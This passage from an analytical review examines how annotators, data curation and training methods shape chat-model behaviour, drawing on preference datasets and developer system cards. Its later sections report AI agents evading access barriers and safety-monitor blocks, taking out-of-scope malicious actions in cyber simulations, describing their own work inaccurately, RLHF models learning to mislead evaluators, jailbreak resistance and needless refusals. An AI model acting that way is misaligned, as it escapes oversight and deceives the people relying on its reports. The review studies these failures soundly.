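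HelpSteer2 gives some idea of how much such filtering matters. Zhang and colleagues kept every judgement and found a kappa of 0.389, while a companion set of filtered comparisons has a kappa of 0.878. Part of that gap may come from the task rather than the filtering, since the first figure is based on separate scores for each answer and the second on direct comparisons. In HelpSteer3-Preference, specialists agreed with each other no more than the general pool did, with a kappa of 0.894 for STEM, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for the general subset.

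Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on each subset, starting from the same Llama 3.3 70B chat model. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a reward model rates a good answer above a faulty one.

| Subset | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1 | 69.7 | 59.5 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 54.8 |
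| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 | 59.5 |

The STEM labels did about as well as the general ones with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. One would hope for this result from specialists, but the table can't separate the effect of their knowledge from the effect of the material they judged. The subsets have different prompts, and the main experiments never gave specialists and non-specialists the same pairs.

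Working programmers annotated the code subset, yet it gave the lowest coding score. JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, so the gap to the general subset is just two pairs and may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause may instead be their instructions, which told the programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks measure only correctness. Instructions can therefore hide any advantage that expertise gives.

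The Llama model was then trained with reinforcement learning against three reward models. The English reward model was trained on the general, STEM and code subsets. The older one, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, was trained on HelpSteer2, which has no specialist subsets.

| Reward model used in training | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench | WildBench, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
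| English | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Multilingual | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| Older model | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 | 57.6 |

Training with the English reward model produced a better chat model than training with the older one, by 6.3 points on Arena Hard and 1.1 on WildBench. The largest lead in any WildBench category was 4.4 points in coding, where specialists had labelled the English reward model's data. The older model's HelpSteer2 comparisons included no code prompts, so code labels from anyone might have helped, not only those from programmers. The two reward models also differ in base model and amount of data, and only 42% of the comparisons used to train the English one came from the STEM and code pools.

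The multilingual row shows why a reward-model score is no substitute for testing the chat model. That reward model had the best RM-Bench score of the three and produced the weakest chat model. (Each run used prompts from its own reward model's training set, so the prompts may be to blame.)

All three benchmarks measure general quality, and none isolates hallucination, refusals or constraint following. The team had also removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers from the data. HelpSteer3-Preference is good evidence that its comparisons can improve a chat model, but it does not measure how much of the improvement came from expertise.

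### Errors that annotators miss

An expert's main advantage ought to be spotting false statements that other people accept. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what makes people accept them. Preference scores captured many kinds of fault fairly well but gave too little weight to factual errors. The researchers also used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and found that assertiveness skewed the number of factual errors annotators perceived. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's answers more assertive.

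When annotators share a mistake, more labels cannot fix it and stronger optimisation makes it worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem by giving people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but they were better at convincing people. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems.

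That result concerns the chat model's behaviour and shows that RLHF can make a model's errors harder to catch. But the experiment varied the training and not the annotators, so it does not show whether specialists would have caught those errors in the same few minutes.

A reward model can also favour wrong answers because of their style. Wang and colleagues report that their English reward model ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one 84.6% of the time when both were short. This fell to 59.8% when the incorrect answer was long, although more than two fifths of the labels had come from people with relevant degrees or work experience. The multilingual model's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. This could happen even if the annotators missed no errors. If longer answers usually deserved to win, the reward model could have learned to favour length, and the remedy would be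 a change in curation, adding pairs in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one.

### Experts who disagree with one another

Even careful experts may not provide a single standard to train on. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists shared a detailed rubric with eight criteria, each on a five-point scale, and practised together for 90 minutes before they began.

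The study uses the intraclass correlation to measure agreement. This is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the criteria, and values under 0.40 are conventionally considered poor.

The psychiatrists agreed least on whether an answer made the model's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2 because they lacked an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that this second psychiatrist scored 4, the first scored 163 a 2. Careful annotators who follow the same rubric can therefore give opposite verdicts. This also matters for rubrics that experts write for a judge model, since experts can agree on the wording and still disagree on how to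 apply it.

The abstract says that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but the paper's breakdown shows slightly higher average disagreement about answers that might reinforce hallucinations (in the psychiatric sense), at 0.602 compared with 0.598 for suicidal ideation. Both are clearly above the 0.461 for answers about ADHD. The paper also contradicts itself about the harm scales, describing 5 as the best score on every criterion in the rubric but treating high harm scores in the results as a sign of more harm. It is therefore unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist found the answers the most harmful or the least harmful.

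Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that no expert holds. This is a fair objection to treating the average as the truth, but it applies less directly to preference training than they suggest, because their measure counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If one psychiatrist rates two answers 4 and 5 and another rates them 2 and 3, their scores differ by two points, but both prefer the second answer. For a reward model trained on comparisons, both sets of ratings would give the same preference. The study collected separate ratings rather than comparisons and did not train a model, so it cannot show how many of the disagreements would remain if the experts compared answers.

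Adding more psychiatrists would make the average rating more reliable. The average of the three ratings has a pooled reliability of 0.525, and the standard formula for averaging implies that about nine raters would reach 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability. But this would only give a stable estimate of what such a panel thinks on average, and would not settle whether a model must remind people that it is an AI.

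In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, which helps decide when expertise should count. Annotators may apply the developer's own standards to new cases, give evidence about some fact, or represent the public. They need knowledge to judge whether a drug interaction is dangerous, but a developer who wants to learn what the community finds offensive needs a representative sample, which a panel of professors would not provide. The dispute over AI reminders looks more like a question of policy, which a developer could settle by writing down a rule that any careful annotator could apply.

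Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, studied expert preferences on questions with no single right answer. They asked 73 people with computer science degrees and a background in software engineering to compare 2,944 pairs of Python programs, with three people judging each pair. Both programs in each pair solved the problem but differed in their comments, modularity, complexity or readability. In one example, one expert strongly preferred a heavily commented program for Fibonacci numbers, while the other two preferred the version with few comments.

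The study's choice of pairs made some disagreement likely, and its scale had no neutral option, so it gives no reason to doubt that programmers would agree about a bug. But it does show a risk in the instructions for HelpSteer3-Preference, which asked programmers to judge whether code had enough comments. On that question, a label may depend mostly on which programmer received the pair.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

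Some labels may not reflect a stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, looked for annotators who judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

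In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If a developer trained a model on these verdicts, excluding different annotators could change which requests the model learned to refuse.

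Not all of the 18.6% is due to inconsistency, since removing the same number of people at random would also flip some close verdicts. The link between consistency and strictness may partly come from the scale, because someone who scored every prompt 100 would look both strict and perfectly consistent. If the two groups are of equal size, filtering one out would move the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13 points given in the abstract, which is the difference between the groups.

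Reversing a verdict does not necessarily correct it. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model. They did not compare experts with non-experts, but they found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little of the inconsistency. Repeating a few questions to check annotators' consistency might therefore work better than screening them by background.

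### Human and AI labels

A language model can label every pair cheaply and without fatigue. Comparing it fairly with people requires both to judge the same items. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind MultiPref, has both human and AI labels for its pairs. It introduces a system that predicts which pairs are worth sending to people and gives the rest to a language model. Reward models trained on the mixture scored 7 to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels. Human labels helped most with prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

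The team also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers from a language model. There the mixture's advantage shrank to at most 2 or 3%, another case in which an improvement in the reward model led to a smaller improvement in the answers. The main comparison is between people and AI, so it gives no separate estimate for the experts.

Ivison and colleagues compared human and AI labels in chat models trained with DPO. Two of their 14 datasets came from AlpacaFarm, one with human preferences and the other with GPT-4's. But the two sets differ in size, so a difference between the resulting models could come from the number of comparisons. UltraFeedback, which has AI labels, did best, so a large gain does not require human labels. But its prompts and answers also differed from those in the other datasets, so the result does not show that GPT-4 labelled those pairs better than people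 would have.

AI labels have biases of their own, and some affect safety. Zhang and colleagues tested a language-model judge on pairs of responses about which people had agreed or disagreed. The judge picked a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs with a clear human preference and in 76% of those that strongly divided people. When people were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. Training on such labels might make a model less cautious on the requests that divide people, although Zhang and colleagues tested only the judge.

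In the study of programmers, most of the language models chose the ends of the scale far more often than the experts did. GPT-5 mini came close to the experts' overall distribution but differed sharply from them on individual pairs. Reward models learn from individual pairs, so the similar distribution would not make up for those differences. Mokhova and colleagues also found that many models were biased towards the program shown first or the one shown second. Qwen3 8B appeared 90% consistent while the order stayed the same, but when they swapped the programs, it never chose the same program as before.

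*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses a suitable design for comparing AI with specialists. Three people with psychiatric training and several language models rated answers in the same 1,000 conversations, and the researchers did not treat the human ratings as absolute truth. This is sensible, because the psychiatrists in the other study agreed so little that an AI judge that matched one of them perfectly would still disagree with the other two. However, the researchers did not train a model on either set of labels.

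Wang and colleagues write that they know of no evidence on how well language models can replace specialist annotators. They take leading developers' continued hiring of specialists as a sign that specialists' labels remain valuable. The hiring shows that developers expect a benefit, but measuring that benefit would require comparing specialists' labels with those from models.

### Targeted human labels

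If AI labels are mostly right, people could spend their time on the ones that are probably wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) proposes a way to find them. A language model labels every pair of responses, and the scores of a reward model trained on those labels are used to identify pairs that the language model may have mislabelled. People correct some of these, and the cycle repeats. On two datasets, HH-RLHF and the summarisation set TL;DR, the method matched full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the human effort.

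Chat models trained on the resulting data also did better in downstream tasks than models trained on all the human labels, so the evidence for carefully selecting what people check extends beyond the reward model. It provides little evidence about experts, because the human labels in HH-RLHF and TL;DR came from crowdworkers and contractors, and matching those labels includes matching the annotators' mistakes.

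The same approach might make specialists affordable, since a pharmacist could check 600 comparisons but hardly 10,000. Choosing the 600 is difficult. A reward model can flag a label that conflicts with the others it has learned from, but if the language model makes the same mistake about a drug every time, the reward model will learn the mistake as a rule and won't flag it. The two older reward models in the Skywork study were also unreliable at identifying bad labels.

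Random checks would guard against this. If 5% of the drug comparisons contained such a mistake, a pharmacist who could recognise it and checked 100 comparisons at random would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

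## What developers report about deployed models

Companies that build chat models know which data they trained each version on, who labelled it and which trial runs failed. Their public reports contain a little of this information, along with test results for models that people use. Those results can show that a behaviour changed between two releases, but rarely why, because a new release usually differs from the old one in many ways.

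### Two reports from 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) compares GPT-4 with its own base model. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, while the post-trained model did much better. Post-training barely affected knowledge, with the average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams going from 73.7% to 74.0%. But it made calibration worse, increasing the average gap between confidence and accuracy on part of MMLU from 0.007 to 0.074.

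GPT-4 therefore became more truthful on one test, but its probabilities became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. The report doesn't show how much each step of post-training contributed to either effect. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' documents, notes that OpenAI also added synthetic comparisons about closed-domain hallucination to the reward model's training data. Any fall in that kind of hallucination could come from those comparisons instead of from human preferences.

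*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, July 2023) reports that Meta set aside millions of public demonstrations and used 27,540 collected through vendors, because fewer but better examples gave better results. Meta then found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those annotators wrote, so it moved the annotators' effort to comparing answers, and they produced more than 1.4 million comparisons. It trained five successive versions of the chat model as new batches of comparisons arrived. Meta used PPO only for the last version and trained the earlier ones to imitate whichever of several sampled answers the reward model scored highest, which is RLHF only in a broader sense.

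Between the 70B base model and the finished chat model, the TruthfulQA score rose from 50.2% to 64.1%, and the share of toxic answers on ToxiGen fell from 24.6% to almost zero. These changes reflect all of the fine-tuning, but Meta also tested the effect of safety data separately. It trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, safety scores rose and helpfulness scores stayed level. The models also refused more harmless prompts, though such refusals remained rare outside a set of deliberately borderline prompts. This is good evidence that data selection affects safety behaviour. Its main weakness is that the scores came from Meta's own reward models, which were trained on the same kind of comparisons.

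### Hallucination scores from different tests

The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) contains figures that many people read as a sign that reasoning models hallucinate more. OpenAI had trained o3, o4-mini and their predecessor o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It tested them on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. The first two columns of figures come from the card.

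| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Remainder | Wrong share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The card doesn't give abstention rates for these tests. The last two columns assume that the published figures are shares of all questions and that the model abstained on the remainder. OpenAI's later post on hallucination supports this reading, since it gives o4-mini an abstention rate of 1% on SimpleQA. (The post's shares of right and wrong answers each differ from the card's by 4 points, so even the same model on the same test can get different scores.)

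On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1. If the assumption holds, the share of questions it attempted was also 29 percentage points higher, with 12 points coming from right answers and 17 from wrong ones. OpenAI likewise explains that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and writes that finding the cause needs more research. The reward is a plausible cause, because a right-or-wrong reward made models stop abstaining in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. But o1 also went through large-scale reinforcement learning, and the card doesn't describe the rewards for any of the three models. It also doesn't specify whether they could search the web during these tests. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) couldn't find any further details of PersonQA.

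The news site Aigazine reports results for the GPT-5 models from a different kind of test, in which an AI grader with web access checked answers to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 Thinking made incorrect claims in 1.1% of cases, GPT-5.1 Thinking in 1.5% and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 0.8%. The shares of responses with at least one major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively. Aigazine describes this as a fall of 30 to 40%, which fits the 34% fall in responses with major errors from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 was 21%.

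The 33% for o3 and the 1.1% for GPT-5 come from different kinds of prompts, so the gap between them doesn't show that hallucination has almost vanished. OpenAI chose the PersonQA questions used for o3 to provoke hallucination, while the GPT-5 prompts imitate ordinary use. Error rates for claims also leave out questions that a model declines to answer, so they can't show how much of an improvement comes from abstaining.

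OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses another test, built from conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the reported error. The difference was largest when the models had very little time to reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update for two smaller models, includes the same kind of test.

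This way of choosing conversations can favour a new model. Suppose two models each make mistakes on 10% of prompts, but not on the same ones. If the test contains only prompts that the first model got wrong, the second will look far better, although both are equally accurate. The size of this effect depends on how many of the reported conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also gave its models a task that would normally require a web search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. According to a later appendix to the card, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%. An invented search is a serious kind of hallucination, but the test measures whether a model is honest about its own work rather than how much it knows about the world.

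Anthropic's tests do record uncertain responses. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial web version of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 60.1% of the questions in 100Q-Hard correctly and gave uncertain responses to 12.9%, so up to 27% of its responses were wrong. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right, but it may have abstained more often, so the rise in right answers doesn't by itself mean that wrong answers fell. Mythos Preview also got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, which Google derived from SimpleQA. The two sets have different questions, so this score isn't comparable with o3's 49% on SimpleQA.

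### Staying within scope

Many deployed models now work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor. For agents, following constraints includes staying within scope, which means doing only what the user has authorised.

OpenAI tested whether agents try to get around a barrier, such as an access-denied error, in the middle of a task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, a second model blocked one of the agent's commands as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to evade the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so the improvement can't come from training on them.

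The card describes two parts of Astra's training that may have caused these results. OpenAI trained Astra on many examples of how to apply its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when training it on other tasks. But the results don't show how much either part contributed, because they compare Astra with an older model rather than with a copy of Astra trained without one of them.

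The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Changing only the wording, to rule out internet use more explicitly, reduced this to 2 of 500 (0.4%). In a sample of runs chosen because they were more likely to go out of scope, Astra always considered the scope in its reasoning but often went ahead anyway. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions.

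In September 2026, OpenAI also gave scope as one of its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

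Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model could continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. It had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence and restraint. The model may have behaved this way because training rewarded finished tasks more reliably than it penalised overstepping. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and at the time of the announcement it still planned to investigate the cause.

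A related fault persisted in the next version, GPT-6.2. OpenAI's card for it, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but that the models more often omitted known obstacles when describing their work.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also claims that the model is much less likely than recent ones to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its boundaries. The claim is based on Anthropic's own automated audit of thousands of simulated situations, and the announcement doesn't link the result to any change in training. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* (November 2026) reports a similar claim, that the next release matched or beat recent models on most alignment measures.

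### Refusals and harmful answers

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of attacks about high-risk biology and Astra resisted 97.3%. OpenAI expected earlier GPT models to do badly because the attacking models had instructions to defeat them. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

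On severe biology requests, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% with GPT-6 Sol, but needless refusals of harmless biology questions also rose, from 1.1% to 3.6%. OpenAI reports that the GPT-6 models improved on both measures in its broader tests.

A new model can also improve on some safety topics and get worse on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. On single requests, a slightly smaller share of its answers were harmless, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. This pattern looks more like the effect of topic-specific data or policies than of an overall improvement in safety training, though Anthropic's summary doesn't identify a cause.

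### What developers disclose about data and annotators

Chalkidis used ten questions to assess the public documents of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The questions covered how the developer hired annotators, where the prompts came from, how much preference data it collected and whether it filtered that data. He found that developers usually explain how annotators compare answers, but give few details of who the annotators are or how they were trained. Developers also document prompt selection and filtering poorly.

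Developers have come to disclose less about their data workers. The InstructGPT paper describes the 40 contractors, their screening and their backgrounds, while OpenAI's documents on GPT-4 and later models add almost nothing on these points. Anthropic's 2022 paper on helpful and harmless assistants describes crowdworkers in the United States and states that the team did not select them by the quality of their labels. Anthropic publicly released about 160,000 comparisons from this work. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic mentions only that outside platforms hire and manage its data workers, and gives no amounts. Chalkidis found no figures for Google's Gemini either.

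He argues that the choice of objectives and data shapes a model's alignment far more than the details of the algorithm. This agrees with the ranking by Ivison and colleagues, but a survey of documents can't establish his claim because it doesn't measure how models behave.

Newer documents give little more detail. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the training data for GPT-5.2 as public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, "human trainers and researchers". This description doesn't specify how much material the trainers provided, what kind it was, or whether they were experts. The section on data and training in the Astra card is equally general.

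Developers sometimes name a specific part of a model's training. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI generated examples in which instructions from the developer and the user conflicted, and trained the models to follow the one with more authority. o3 then performed about as well as o1 on tests of this, and o4-mini slightly worse. The missing step is an ablation, which means training the same model again without that part and comparing the results. Meta's experiment with different amounts of safety data comes close to an ablation.

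### What the hiring of specialists shows

Wang and colleagues argue that the continued hiring of specialists suggests their labels are valuable. This is somewhat persuasive, since large developers can run experiments that they never publish, and a company that keeps paying for experts when cheaper labels are available probably expects some benefit.

But a purchase shows only that the buyer expects the benefit to exceed the price. Suppose a pharmacist charges $40 for a comparison that a generalist would make for $4. A developer might pay the extra $36 to greatly reduce dangerous medical errors, to gain one more point on a medical benchmark, or because it hasn't tested the difference and doesn't want to take the risk.

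Hiring also doesn't show which behaviour improves. A mathematician who writes problems for RLVR may greatly improve a model's reasoning without affecting its refusals. Some experts may not contribute to training at all. Anthropic, quoted by Chalkidis, describes data workers as choosing between answers for training, but also evaluating models and looking for safety weaknesses.

Before launching dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra, OpenAI asked highly technical testers to trick the agents into leaking data or exceeding their instructions. The testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI then changed the confirmation policy, the instructions that tell the agents when to ask the user first, and reports that this reduced the problems in the situations it retested. The testers helped improve the product's behaviour through its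 instructions, without labelling any training data.

### What else changes between releases

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data mix to how answers were graded during reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell how much any one change contributed.

Model size also matters. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes both models as faster and cheaper than Astra but trained with similar methods. Astra resisted 97.3% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, Sol 85.8% and Luna 73.8%. If the methods were similar, much of the 23.5-point gap between Astra and Luna probably comes from differences in capability.

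Reasoning time can change the result for a single model. Astra failed to mention the broken search tool in 1.6% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, but in 3.3% when it had a simulated time budget of 30 minutes instead.

Access to search can change whether training appears to increase or reduce wrong answers. In the TruthRL experiments, access to documents reversed the apparent effect of the right-or-wrong reward. Comparing an older model without search to a newer one with it could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the training method.

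Safety filters outside the model also affect how deployed models behave. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two products are the same model with different safeguards, so if one refuses a request that the other answers, RLHF does not explain the difference. OpenAI runs many of its tests without such filters, so the results measure the model itself more accurately but are less representative of what users experience. Astra can also apply stricter refusal rules to users whom OpenAI has flagged as high-risk, so two people may get different answers from the same weights.

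Models' awareness of being tested may also distort comparisons. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra took roughly half as many seriously misaligned actions as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The gap in misaligned actions was about the same when OpenAI excluded those runs, though this doesn't rule out an effect from suspicions that the models didn't write down. The models also used different system prompts, which could have affected the results.

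Another OpenAI test shows that system prompts can have a large effect. It measured how often agents in simulated workplaces caused harm, such as unauthorised payments or data leaks, with and without the confirmation policy.

| Harmful outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The newer model was safer in both conditions, but the policy reduced its lead from 15.4 points to 5.0. If OpenAI had introduced the policy together with Astra and published only the first and last of these four figures, harmful outcomes would have appeared to fall by 15.8 points. Giving the older model the policy could have achieved about two thirds of that reduction.

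## How an experiment could separate the three sources

OpenAI's test of agents in simulated workplaces separated the effect of the model from the effect of the confirmation policy by running all four combinations of model and policy. Researchers could run the same kind of experiment, called a factorial experiment, on post-training by training a separate copy of one base model for each combination of training method, data selection and annotator.

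### Eighteen copies of one model

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Training method | SFT on the preferred answers, DPO, or online reinforcement learning |
| Data selection | Random or curated |
| Annotator | Crowdworker, expert or AI |

These settings make 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. Every copy starts with the same short round of SFT, because a base model rarely writes two answers worth comparing. The checkpoint from that round then writes two answers to each prompt in a large pool. This is more expensive than using public datasets, but Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one.

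The random and curated sets contain equal numbers of pairs from this pool, and the researchers must choose both sets before anyone labels them. Djuhera and colleagues kept pairs whose labels agreed with a reward model's scores, which is sensible when there is only one set of labels. With three groups of annotators, that rule would keep different pairs for each group, so a comparison of experts with crowdworkers would also compare different texts.

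"Curated" can mean better prompts or better answers to the same prompts. *AutoMaster* (2026), which describes an AI agent that improves the demonstrations used to train a model, isolates the effect of better answers. It trains another copy of the model on ordinary demonstrations of the same tasks, with the same number of examples per task, so the two copies differ only in the answers in their training data.

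All annotators would judge the same pairs under the same written instructions, and the human annotators would have the same time limit and reference works. An extra group of crowdworkers with more time would show how much of any expert advantage comes from time alone.

If both groups provide the same number of labels, the experiment shows whether expert labels are better than crowdworker labels, but not which are better value for money. A second version therefore gives each group the same budget. For *AlpacaFarm*, a framework for studying preference training cheaply, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $3,000 to label 10,000 pairs. The median pay was $21 an hour, which implies about 70 labels an hour. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered experts $250 an hour. The table combines these figures with the price of Dubois and colleagues' AI labels.

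| Annotator | Cost per label | Labels for $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | $0.30 | 10,000 |
| Expert at the crowdworkers' pace | about $3.60 | about 840 |
| Expert taking 10 minutes per pair | about $42 | 72 |
| AI, at 2023 prices | $0.012 | 250,000 |

The cost-matched version can't keep the pairs the same, because 72 labels cover only a small part of the pool and 250,000 would need a much larger pool. It measures the value of a budget, which depends on both the quality and the number of labels the budget buys.

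### Giving each method the same information

SFT on the preferred answers is at a disadvantage because it leaves out the rejected ones. Dubois and colleagues tried to fix this with reward conditioning, which trains the model on both answers, each marked as preferred or rejected by the annotator. It then uses the "preferred" marker whenever the model answers a user.

Neither further SFT on the preferred answers nor reward conditioning improved the SFT model. In human comparisons against DaVinci003, the SFT model won 44.3% of the time, falling to 37.9% after further SFT, while PPO on the same preference data reached 55.1%. With AI judges, reward conditioning scored 32.4%, compared with 36.7% for the starting model. Imitating the preferred answer may have taught the model little because it was only the better of two answers the model had written itself.

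Another control is to train on both answers without any marker. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) includes this among its baselines, along with SFT on the preferred answers. The unmarked version doesn't use the labels, so the difference between the two baselines shows what the labels contribute under SFT.

SFT can also use a reward model. In expert iteration (which involves no human experts), the model learns to imitate the highest-scoring of its own answers to new prompts, as early versions of Llama 2's chat model did. Dubois and colleagues got a 45.7% win rate this way, still well below PPO. Including expert iteration in the experiment would help isolate what reinforcement learning adds, because both use a reward model and extra prompts.

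Online reinforcement learning trains on answers the model generates during training. The experiment can't control for this difference, because SFT or DPO trained on such answers would no longer be ordinary SFT or DPO. The methods also need different settings. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), SFT ran for 20 passes through the data, while DPO ran for three at a tenth of the learning rate. Using the same settings for both would handicap at least one of them, so it is fairer to give each method the same number of trial runs for choosing its settings, including β.

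The researchers should also use the same rule to decide when to stop training each copy, and apply it on prompts that they don't use in the final test, because a fixed amount of training could favour one group of annotators. With human labels, Dubois and colleagues' models improved at first, then got worse with further optimisation against the reward model. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which were much more consistent, the models didn't get worse.

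### Dividing the credit

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model hallucinates on 40% of test prompts after SFT on randomly selected data, and that curation and reinforcement learning (RL) change the rate as follows.

| | Random data | Curated data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40% | 36% |
| RL | 38% | 24% |

Together, RL and curation reduce hallucination by 16 points. If RL comes first, it accounts for 2 points (from 40 to 38) and curation accounts for the other 14. If curation comes first, it accounts for 4 points (from 40 to 36) and RL accounts for the other 12. Their separate effects add up to only 6 points, so the other 10, called the interaction, appear only when the two are combined.

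The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the credit by averaging over the possible orders:

$$\text{RL}=\frac{(40-38)+(36-24)}{2}=7\qquad \text{Curation}=\frac{(40-36)+(38-24)}{2}=9$$

The two values add up to 16, as they should, because the method gives each ingredient half of the interaction. That equal split is a convention, and no experiment could show that 5 of the 10 points belong to RL.

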